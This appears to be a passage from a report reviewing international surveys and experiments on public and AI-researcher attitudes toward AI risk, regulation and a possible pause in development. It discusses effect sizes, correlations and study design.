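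A larger study, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). Concern about harms such as cyberattacks, misinformation and job losses was about equally common in advanced economies (79%) and emerging ones (78%). But 90% of people in emerging economies expected benefits from AI, compared with 79% in advanced ones. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks ranged from 30% in Australia to 74% in Nigeria.

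*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries, conducted mostly by phone or face to face. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. By June 2026, the US figure was 52%, according to Pew Research Center.

A country's rank depends a lot on the question. Brazil is among the most worried countries in Poushter and colleagues' survey, with 48% more concerned than excited. In the Melbourne study, however, 44% of Brazilians thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Only 29% of Germans in the first survey were more concerned than excited, but another 53% were equally concerned and excited.

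### Choosing between safety and innovation

The best evidence on what people in different countries want comes from Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed at least 2,000 people each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey asked whether AI requires regulation and included a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between pairs of proposals with randomly varied features.

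Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

The features of each proposal varied at random, so proposals for safety and proposals for innovation were equally likely to involve governments or firms, and national or international rules. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the purpose. People chose 56% of the proposals that put safety first and 44% of those that put innovation first. This 12-point gap understates the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety about 61% of the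 time.

The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. People preferred governments to technology firms by 3 points, though they had no clear preference between the two for AI in the workplace. They also preferred international to national rules by 3 points, and this preference was strongest for warfare, at 5 points.

The preference for safety varied widely between countries. It was 22 points in the United Kingdom and 21 in Germany, but only 3 in India and 1 in China. When the two proposals had different purposes, Britons chose safety about 70% of the time and Chinese respondents about 51%. If people in China had no preference, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time, so the Chinese result was not statistically significant at the usual 5% cut-off (p = 0.072). The Indian result also just missed significance. Both results become significant without survey weights,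 so people in the two countries may well slightly prefer safety.

Chinese respondents did have clear views on other features, so they were not choosing at random. They preferred governments to technology firms by 10 points, the largest gap in any country, and national to international rules by 4 points. They also passed an attention check more often (69%) than the whole sample (61%).

Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones by 3 to 7 points. This matters for any coordinated slowdown because people in the two leading AI powers are the least drawn to international rules. They may still support such rules, since at least 60% of people in every country surveyed supported international AI law when the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked about it by itself.

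The table shows optimism and worry beside Lundgren and Tallberg's results. The share who think benefits outweigh risks comes from the Melbourne study. The share more concerned than excited comes from Poushter and colleagues, who did not survey China.

| Country | Benefits outweigh risks | More concerned than excited | Average support for regulation (1 to 7) | Preference for safety over innovation |
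|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 69% | | 5.59 | 1 point (not significant) |
| United Kingdom | 37% | 39% | 5.54 | 22 points |
| United States | 35% | 50% | 5.40 | 17 points |
| Germany | 37% | 29% | 5.30 | 21 points |
| Brazil | 44% | 48% | 5.28 | 9 points |
| South Africa | 51% | 30% | 5.07 | 14 points |
| India | 55% | 19% | 4.77 | 3 points (not significant) |

China and the United Kingdom support regulation almost equally, although the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks is nearly twice as high in China. Across the seven countries, the correlation between this optimism and support for regulation is only −0.11. Without China it is −0.92, because in the other six countries support for regulation falls quite steadily as optimism rises. With so few countries, a single one can greatly change the correlation, and there is no good reason to leave China out.

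The preference for safety falls more consistently as optimism rises. The correlation is −0.88 with China included and −0.82 without it. The preference for safety is less closely related to concern, the other measure of worry. Their correlation is 0.33 among the six countries that Poushter and colleagues surveyed, largely because Brazilians report a lot of concern but only a modest preference for safety.

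Changes over time also suggest that optimism can change without a change in general support for regulation. In 17 countries that the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed twice, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50% in 2022 to 41% in 2024. In Brazil it fell from 71% to 44%. Across the 17 countries, the share who thought AI regulation was needed was 71% in both years. Perhaps the people who became more pessimistic had mostly wanted regulation already.

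### Worried people and worried countries

Among individuals, those who worry more about AI also tend to be more supportive of regulation. But in Lundgren and Tallberg's regression, several other characteristics predicted support about as strongly as perceived risk did.

| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| High rather than low education | 0.66 |
| AI seen as a risk rather than an opportunity | 0.63 |
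| High rather than low income | 0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18 to 34 | 0.60 |
| High rather than low knowledge of AI | 0.26 |
| High rather than low trust in technology firms | 0.13 (not significant) |
| High rather than low trust in government | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Left rather than centre | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Right rather than centre | −0.04 (not significant) |

Political ideology hardly mattered, at least as Lundgren and Tallberg measured it, with questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility to provide for people. Their full model explains 15% of the variation in support.

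Support for regulation does not rise steadily with perceived risk. People who thought AI was neither an opportunity nor a risk supported regulation 0.21 points less than people who saw it as an opportunity. Some of them may not have thought much about AI. This group's lower support helps explain why the simple correlation between perceived risk and support for regulation is only 0.11, which means perceived risk accounts for about 1% of the variation in support.

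Perceived risk better predicts which rules people want than whether they want rules at all. People who saw AI as a risk favored safety over innovation much more strongly than those who saw it as an opportunity. People who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable also favored safety more, although they were very slightly less supportive of regulation in general (a correlation of −0.07). This resembles the earlier German result, in which fear of uncontrollable AI predicted whether people wanted stricter rules but not whether they wanted any rules.

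A pattern between countries may not hold between people, and assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy. The two imaginary countries in this table show how the patterns can differ.

| | Share who are worried | Support among the worried | Support among everyone else | Overall support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 95% | 75% | 81% |
| Country B | 60% | 80% | 60% | 72% |

In both countries, worried people are 20 points more likely than others to support regulation. Country A has half as many worried people, but its overall support is higher because something else, such as a tradition of strong government, raises everyone's support there by 15 points. A researcher who had only the national totals might conclude that worry makes people oppose regulation.

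Individuals who see AI as a risk support regulation more, but this link does not explain the differences between countries. Suppose the share of people who see AI as a risk rather than an opportunity is 40 percentage points higher in one country than in another. If those people support regulation 0.63 points more than others do, the first country's average support will be only about 0.25 points higher (0.40 × 0.63). The actual difference between China and India is 0.82 points, and optimism would not predict its direction. Differences between the seven countries make up less than 3% of the variation in support for regulation, and the rest is between people in the same country.

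### Why optimistic countries may support regulation

The most convincing explanations for China's high support are what the question measures and who answered it. Hopes for economic growth are more useful for explaining why Chinese respondents only slightly preferred safety to innovation.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the weak preference for safety in China and India reflects a wish for technology-driven growth. The Melbourne study supports this, since 82% of people in emerging economies had personally experienced or observed AI's benefits, compared with 65% in advanced ones. AI may also be more valuable where it fills gaps, such as a shortage of doctors. People who expect more from AI also have more to lose from a rule that slows it down. But this doesn't explain why China is the most supportive of regulation and India the least, or why South Africans, who are more optimistic than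 Brazilians, have a stronger preference for safety.

"Regulation" probably means something different in China than in the West. The Chinese government both promotes AI and controls it, so a Chinese respondent who supports regulation may be thinking of a state that helps the industry grow. The conjoint results fit this reading. The published coefficients imply that Chinese respondents would choose a national, government-run rule that promotes innovation about 57% of the time, compared with 43% for Americans and 40% for Britons.

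Views of existing rules follow the same pattern. In the Melbourne study, 69% of people in China considered current AI rules and safeguards adequate, compared with 33% in the United Kingdom and 29% in the United States. A Chinese respondent who agrees that AI requires regulation may therefore be endorsing existing rules, while an American who agrees is more likely to want new ones. In India, 73% considered the current rules adequate, and a majority thought there was too much AI regulation. India was the only one of the 47 countries where fewer than half (48%) said regulation was needed. Indians may have taken "regulation" to mean additional rules.

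Trust in government is a less satisfactory explanation. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. If such trust made people want regulation, India should be near the top of the table, but it is at the bottom. People who trust their government may welcome new rules, or may see no need for them because they expect officials to act if something goes wrong. High trust could help explain why Chinese respondents clearly preferred governments to technology firms, but Indians had no clear preference between the two despite their high trust.

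The samples also differ from the populations they are meant to represent. Lundgren and Tallberg used online panels, which tend to attract educated and better-off people, and probably more city dwellers than villagers. In India, 58% of respondents had a university degree or expected to get one, and only 5% had little education. Survey weights partly correct for this, but some Indian respondents then count as much as 17 people each, which makes the results less precise. Weights also can't add people who are never online. In Poushter and colleagues' face-to-face survey in India, fewer than half of respondents had heard or read anything about AI.

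Income may matter more for China's position. Before weighting, 35% of Chinese respondents had high incomes and 11% had low ones, compared with 14% and 54% of British respondents. The weights adjust for age, sex and education but not for income. Since better-off people support regulation more, the regression coefficients imply that this income difference alone would raise the Chinese average by about 0.2 points relative to the British one. The raw Chinese average was slightly higher than the British one, but with all the measured characteristics and attitudes held fixed, Chinese respondents were 0.30 points less supportive. The researchers set income brackets separately for each country, so some of the income difference may come from the cutoffs they chose.

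The Chinese respondents' unusual incomes explain much less of China's weak preference for safety. Across all seven countries, respondents with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job had a preference for safety 8.5 points weaker than respondents with none of these. Even if that gap applied to every Chinese respondent with a high income, it would lower China's figure by only about 3 points, and China is 11 points below the pooled result.

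A habit of agreeing with statements could also raise Chinese support for regulation. Chinese respondents rated all the proposals higher than others did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. Chinese answers on whether AI requires regulation also varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.00, compared with 1.44 to 1.97 in the other countries. With other characteristics held fixed, Chinese respondents seem to have been somewhat more likely than Britons to at least "somewhat agree", even though their average was lower. This suggests that nearly everyone agreed mildly, not that demand for regulation was strong.

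The choice between two proposals is a fairer comparison because a respondent can't agree with both. It excludes China's high support for regulation and leaves only the country's weak preference for safety, as one would expect from an optimistic country. However, a habit of agreeing with survey statements doesn't explain the Indian results. Most Indians agreed that existing AI rules were adequate and that there was too much regulation, but most did not agree that regulation was needed.

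## Whether changing people's beliefs changes the policy they want

Americans who see more danger in AI tend to be more supportive of slowing it down, but convincing them that the danger is small might not reduce their support. Experiments can test this by changing what people believe. Few experiments on AI have measured both catastrophe estimates and support for a pause, and some of these had no control group.

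### What a suitable experiment looks like

Suppose researchers randomly assign half of 4,000 people to read an article arguing that AI could cause human extinction, and the other half to read one on an unrelated subject. They then ask everyone for a catastrophe estimate and a view on a pause. Because the assignment was random, the two halves should have started out alike in trust, politics and fear of AI. If the average estimate is 25% in the first half and 15% in the second, the article raised estimates by 10 points. If 55% of the first half and 50% of the second support a pause, it raised support by 5 points.

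If the article raised the catastrophe estimate by 10 points and support by 5, each extra point on the estimate added half a point of support, provided the article affected support only through the estimate. If the article also lowered trust in AI companies, and that produced 3 of the 5 points, the higher estimate produced only 2, or a fifth of a point of support for each point on the estimate.

Researchers often check whether the readers with the highest estimates are also the most supportive of a pause. This brings back the problem the experiment was meant to remove, because only reading the article was randomly assigned, not believing it. The readers who believed it may already have distrusted AI companies, in which case they would have been more supportive of a pause even without reading it.

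Using several articles works better than using one. One article could make AI seem more dangerous without mentioning companies or policies, another could make it seem safer, and a third could criticise the companies without suggesting that AI is dangerous. If people's estimates of the danger affect their support for a policy, that support should rise after the first article and fall after the second. The third would show how much distrust of the companies affects support by itself.

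Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with some of these features, but about jobs rather than extinction. They planned to show each of 1,500 people a randomly chosen video about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated theorem in economics. They would then measure people's expectations about the labour market and support for AI regulation. The registry lists no results yet.

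### Warnings about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited online. Randomly assigned groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

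The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the second rise could be due to chance given how many hypotheses the researchers tested. If existential headlines also make people worry more about immediate harms, either worry could explain a change in their policy views.

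*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, notes that talk of extinction could distract regulators and funders even if it doesn't distract individuals.

Someone can think AI capable of killing everyone without expecting it to, so the capability rating is not quite a catastrophe estimate. Hoes and Gilardi later asked how likely each outcome was within ten years, but their article doesn't report how the headlines affected the perceived likelihood of existential harm, or the results of their questions about a petition for responsible AI and about AI policies. They have published the data, so other researchers could check whether the headlines changed policy views.

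A single argument may hardly change people's estimates. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and answered again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3%. One of the arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, so some of the changes probably came from people guessing again.

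In an earlier round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 of 40 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main poll, the argument that experts are worried did worst. One reader suggested this was because it gave 5% as an example of the experts' odds, while participants' estimates had started at an average of 24%.

News coverage seems to have had a larger effect in April 2023. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, about 300 Americans answered questions before and after reading or watching one news item about AI risk. The share who said AI labs should pause training of systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. Support for a government-enforced pause if the labs did not act quickly rose from 22% to 35%. The organization reports in a companion post that average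 extinction estimates rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item.

Estimates and support for a pause rose together, but the study had no control group, and several items argued openly for a pause. Support was highest, at 54%, after CNN and CNBC items in which the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus argued for one. An essay in Time by Eliezer Yudkowsky raised estimates slightly more than either did. With only 50 people per item, these differences could be chance. Averaged over the items, estimates rose by about 8 points, and support for a pause by the labs rose by about 2 points for each point on the estimate. At that rate, lowering the average estimate by 12 points would eliminate the original 24% support. That is hard to believe, which suggests that the items also increased support in ways other than raising estimates.

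Asking people whether they have changed their minds provides even weaker evidence. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% reported more concern and 80% reported more support for federal regulation. Some may have been reluctant to say that the material had no effect.

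People can also become more afraid of AI without new reason to expect a catastrophe. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about identifiable victims raised it more than statistical ones.

Making people more aware of the danger doesn't necessarily increase their support for every response, either. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* found that news items made American and Dutch participants more aware of the risk but no more likely to endorse military involvement in AI development. In the focus groups run by Engagious, some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their doubts concerned r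 in the decision rule, the share of the risk that national rules would remove, so a higher catastrophe estimate might not have changed their view of those rules.

### News about jobs

There is better experimental evidence that messages about jobs affect policy views. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, and gave a comparison group a placebo. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people who did the type of work it covered. But only people who knew more about technology responded strongly, perhaps because they could more easily see how a general forecast could apply to real jobs.

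A larger experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Randomly assigned groups read a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement on automation and AI, and a control group read none. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

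These effects may not come entirely from changed beliefs about jobs, because each statement also promised matching policies. The pessimistic politician predicted job losses and then promised to protect workers, so some readers may have just liked the promise. The share of people who gave job losses as a reason for intervening rose by 12.1 points, but some of them could have been repeating what they had just read. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation as a specific policy. The optimistic statement is unlikely to have done this by frightening people, so perhaps reading about AI made them feel that somebody should manage it.

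The statements did not make people more willing to act, and reading an optimistic or balanced one reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Across the sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% signed.

Threats to people's own jobs may affect their views on AI policy specifically. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and co-authors, who showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

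Policy views can also change without a change in the belief that researchers expected to drive them. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age British adults try generative AI. They did not feel more at risk and became more positive about the technology, but they supported progressive social policy more than the control group did. The researchers think concern for society outweighed self-interest. If they had measured only policy views, they could easily have concluded that trying AI made people fear for their jobs.

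### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares studied an event held in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matched surveys before and after the event.

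Survey respondents were told to assume, when estimating the risk of catastrophe, that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. This suits the decision rule, in which p is the risk without the measure. Without that instruction, someone might give a low estimate because she expects governments to adopt a strict policy.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and the rest kept the same range. Those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points, while those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

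The surveys had no questions about a pause, a ban or a treaty. The closest question to policy was whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%, or about 11 more people. Someone who wants more money for safety research but no slowdown could also strongly agree.

The study had no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice, or of answering just after a speaker makes his case. The audience was also unusual. In a 2023 national poll, 70% agreed with the same statement about priorities, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People who choose to attend a talk on extinction may be easier to persuade than people who wouldn't, but they also have less room to become more worried.

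A small randomised study of specialists also found no significant change in beliefs. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave each of 111 AI experts one of four readings. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. With fewer than 30 people per reading on average, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

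### When dislike of AI comes first

Policy views may also influence catastrophe estimates. Someone who resents AI companies and wants them stopped may answer 90% to a question about extinction to express that feeling. She may also sincerely believe the number because she has paid more attention to bad news about an industry she already disliked. The experiments on other technologies by Efendic and colleagues, described earlier, show that attitudes can affect risk estimates in this way, since texts claiming high benefits made people rate the risks lower.

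People's values could shape both their catastrophe estimates and the policies they want. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which surveyed 3,524 US adults, found that individualism, egalitarianism, general risk aversion and scepticism about technology were important drivers of attitudes to AI.

Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between perceived risk and support for a slowdown, which fits all these explanations. They hypothesized that perceived risk and trust influence policy support, but they measured everything in a single survey, and the correlation would be the same if policy support influenced perceived risk instead.

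Experiments could also test whether people's attitudes to AI companies and policies change their catastrophe estimates. Researchers could tell a random half of respondents about an AI company that underpaid its staff or evaded tax, which has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. If that half then gives higher catastrophe estimates than the other, dislike of the company has raised them. Researchers could also tell supporters of a party that its leaders favour a pause, without giving the leaders' reasons, and see whether catastrophe estimates rise along with support for the pause.

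Another way is a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. With two interviews, researchers can fit two equations:

support₂ = a × support₁ + b × estimate₁

estimate₂ = c × estimate₁ + d × support₁

Both b and d can be positive. If b is positive, people who gave higher estimates at first later supported a pause more than others who had started with the same level of support. If d is positive, people who were more supportive at first later gave higher estimates than others who had started with the same estimate.

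Noisy answers can create a false reverse path. Suppose that nobody's belief changes between the interviews, that belief in extinction has a true correlation of 0.50 with support, and that the survey measures support perfectly but estimates with a reliability of only 0.40. The first estimate then has a correlation of 0.50 × √0.40, or 0.316, with support, and 0.40 with the second estimate. The standardised coefficient for the reverse path is

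d = (0.316 − 0.40 × 0.316) / (1 − 0.316²) ≈ 0.21

The researcher would conclude that wanting a pause makes people raise their estimates, even though no one's beliefs had changed. As in the earlier regression example, the analysis attributes the noisy answer's predictive power to the better-measured one. Asking several questions about extinction in each interview would reduce the problem.

A panel also can't rule out a common cause that affects one answer sooner than the other. If a scandal makes people distrust AI companies, they might raise their estimates within days but take months to decide that they want a pause, so the estimates would appear to cause the change in policy views. Panels are therefore most useful when combined with experiments, such as giving a random half of the members a warning and interviewing everyone again later.

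### How far policy views move, and for how long

The table compares the main results for messages about extinction and jobs.

| Study | What people read, watched or heard | Change in belief | Change in policy view | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about existential risk | AI's capability for existential harm 0.25 to 0.28 points higher (five-point scale) | Not given in the article | Yes |
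| Existential Risk Observatory | A news item on AI risk | Extinction estimate 4 to 11 points higher | Support for a pause by AI labs 15 points higher | No |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | Catastrophe estimate about 6 points higher | Agreement that the risk is a global priority 3 points higher | No |
| Battiston and colleagues | A pessimistic statement about jobs | Mentions of job losses 12.1 points higher | Demand for intervention 6.7 points higher | Yes |

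The message about jobs has the best-supported effect on policy views, though a modest one. Warnings about extinction can raise people's estimates of the danger and probably increase support for a pause among some people, but these results don't show how much of that increase comes from the higher estimates. The Seismic message test doesn't show this either, because it didn't measure policy views.

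Small effects are also hard to detect. When about half the public supports a pause, an experiment needs roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 2-point change takes about 9,800 per group. If one article raises estimates by only a point or two, a survey of ordinary size could easily fail to detect a real effect on policy preferences.

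It is unknown how long any of these changes last. Existential Risk Observatory measured only short-term effects, and Kestin and Soares surveyed people at the event itself. Outside an experiment, people also hear rebuttals, and in AI Impacts' small early poll, adding counterarguments led more people to lower their estimates than to raise them. A longer test could interview participants again after a month, during which a random half of them would be shown the main counterarguments.

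## What AI researchers estimate and which policies they favour

AI researchers are much more likely to want more safety research than to want slower progress. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 70% wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks higher priority, while 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity's future. No published survey appears to show whether the researchers with the highest catastrophe estimates are the ones who want a slowdown, and none appears to have collected both catastrophe estimates and views on a pause from staff at AI companies. The closest evidence is a small survey by Severin Field, in which experts who took the risks more seriously wanted to wait longer before anyone builds AI that outdoes the best human scientists.

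AI Impacts repeated its 2023 survey in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* still described the new results as coming soon. The other recent expert surveys cover risks in much more detail than policies.

### Newer surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, which it describes in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In May and June 2026, the experts estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Their median estimates, published in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), depended heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030.

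| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These medians imply that a policy that turned the rapid scenario into the slow one would remove about four fifths of the risk by 2100, which is a very high value of r in the decision rule. C would also be high, because it would include much of what such capable AI could offer. But progress could also be slow because researchers run into technical obstacles, so the forecasts don't show how much risk the experts think a deliberate slowdown would remove.

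The published results don't show whether the experts want a slowdown, but they include a forecast of what governments will do. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, though an expert can expect such a restriction and still oppose it.

A second recent survey comes closer to showing what experts think policy could achieve. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds of this Delphi study, the experts could see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and revise their own. They estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do within five years, first if governments and companies carried on as before, and then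 if both made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

The table shows the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for five of the risks. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Risk | Existing practices | Pragmatic measures | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
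| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | about 58% |

These estimates use a broader definition of catastrophe than the earlier ones. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in financial losses, as catastrophic. A bad enough cyberattack could cause such losses without threatening humanity's survival.

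The last column is still useful because hardly any other survey gives a figure for r. Experts who think ordinary measures would remove about half of a 20% risk have a strong reason to support them. However, the survey described the measures as cost-effective, which makes it hard to imagine them failing. It also didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have pictured compulsory safety tests and another a tax on data centres.

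The AI risk experts also picked the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, but only 26.8% picked them, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of a shared sense of reality and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by 21.6%.

The experts considered AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies highly or primarily responsible for addressing most of the risks, where the developers were those of general-purpose AI. They rated the public as highly vulnerable but much less responsible. This suggests broad support for some kind of regulation, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which measures anyone should adopt. An expert who holds governments responsible might favour anything from reporting rules to a ban.

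### How wording changes researchers' estimates

The 2023 survey remains the best source on AI researchers in general, because AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before. All respondents rated how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) would be. Each also answered one of three more direct questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

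| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Long-run effects are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second question produced the highest estimates, although it covers only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome in the first. A consistent group would give it an equal or lower probability. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the gap between the means (3.2 points) is about 2.7 times its standard error. Mentioning loss of control probably gave researchers a concrete story to picture, which would be an example of the conjunction fallacy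 described earlier.

Adding a 100-year time limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The mean was much lower for the question on long-run effects, where researchers had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Having to assign some probability to the good outcomes may have kept some researchers from giving extinction 30% or 50%.

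For the three direct questions, the means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the first question, at least a quarter of the researchers gave 19% or more. The usual summary that "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" leaves out a lot of disagreement, and the policy views of researchers well above the median matter most for this report.

Some of these researchers weren't thinking of extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledges in the AI Impacts reply to critics that it is unclear how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that researchers often express more concern about other things. Someone who expects AI to leave a few companies or governments in permanent control could give a probability of 20% and want those companies broken up but AI progress to continue at full speed.

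### The best speed and the priority of safety research

Researchers disagreed about which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future.

| Preferred speed, 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slightly more researchers preferred faster progress (38%) than slower (35%), and three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". A pause is closer to "much slower" than to "somewhat slower", so support for a pause was probably low. But the question was about which speed would be good and didn't mention any policy, so a researcher could prefer slower progress and still oppose every law that might slow it.

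The answers are also relative to the speed of progress in October 2023. If AI has advanced faster since then, some of the 27% who were content with that speed would now have to ask for a slowdown to return to it.

Grace and colleagues did not publish a breakdown of preferred speed by catastrophe estimate, and the totals are consistent with either a correlation or none. Half of the researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance might have wanted slower progress, compared with 26% of the others. That would be a correlation of about 0.24, weaker than the one between perceived risk and support for a slowdown among the US public. The share could also have been 35% in both groups, which would mean no correlation.

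The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers could settle this. They could also compare each person's two estimates, from the questions on long-run effects and extinction, to measure the noise in the estimates and correct the correlation for it.

AI researchers seem to have come to favour safety research for some reason other than higher catastrophe estimates, though the evidence is indirect. The share who thought society should prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Their median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three years, and the mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023.

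One possible explanation is that researchers had become less hopeful. The median probability they gave to extremely good outcomes fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. They also came to rate one technical problem, described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as more important and more difficult. In this problem, an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. But only 167 researchers answered the question on safety research in 2016, and the surveys before 2023 covered only two of the six venues, so the trend is less precise than the 2023 figures.

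Support was 70% for more safety research and 35% for slower progress, so at least 35% of researchers wanted the first without the second. This difference is easier to explain. More safety research takes some money and talent but delays few of AI's benefits, so C is small. It also appeals to researchers because research is their job.

### Field's survey

Field asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, when humanity should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. They could answer never; eventually, but not soon; soon, but not as fast as possible; or as fast as possible. Answering "eventually, but not soon" comes close to supporting a slowdown, though the question didn't ask about a pause.

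Experts who took catastrophic risks more seriously also wanted AGI later, which Field reports as one of the strongest correlations in his data. Those who wanted AGI soon also agreed more that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, averaging 3.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted AGI.

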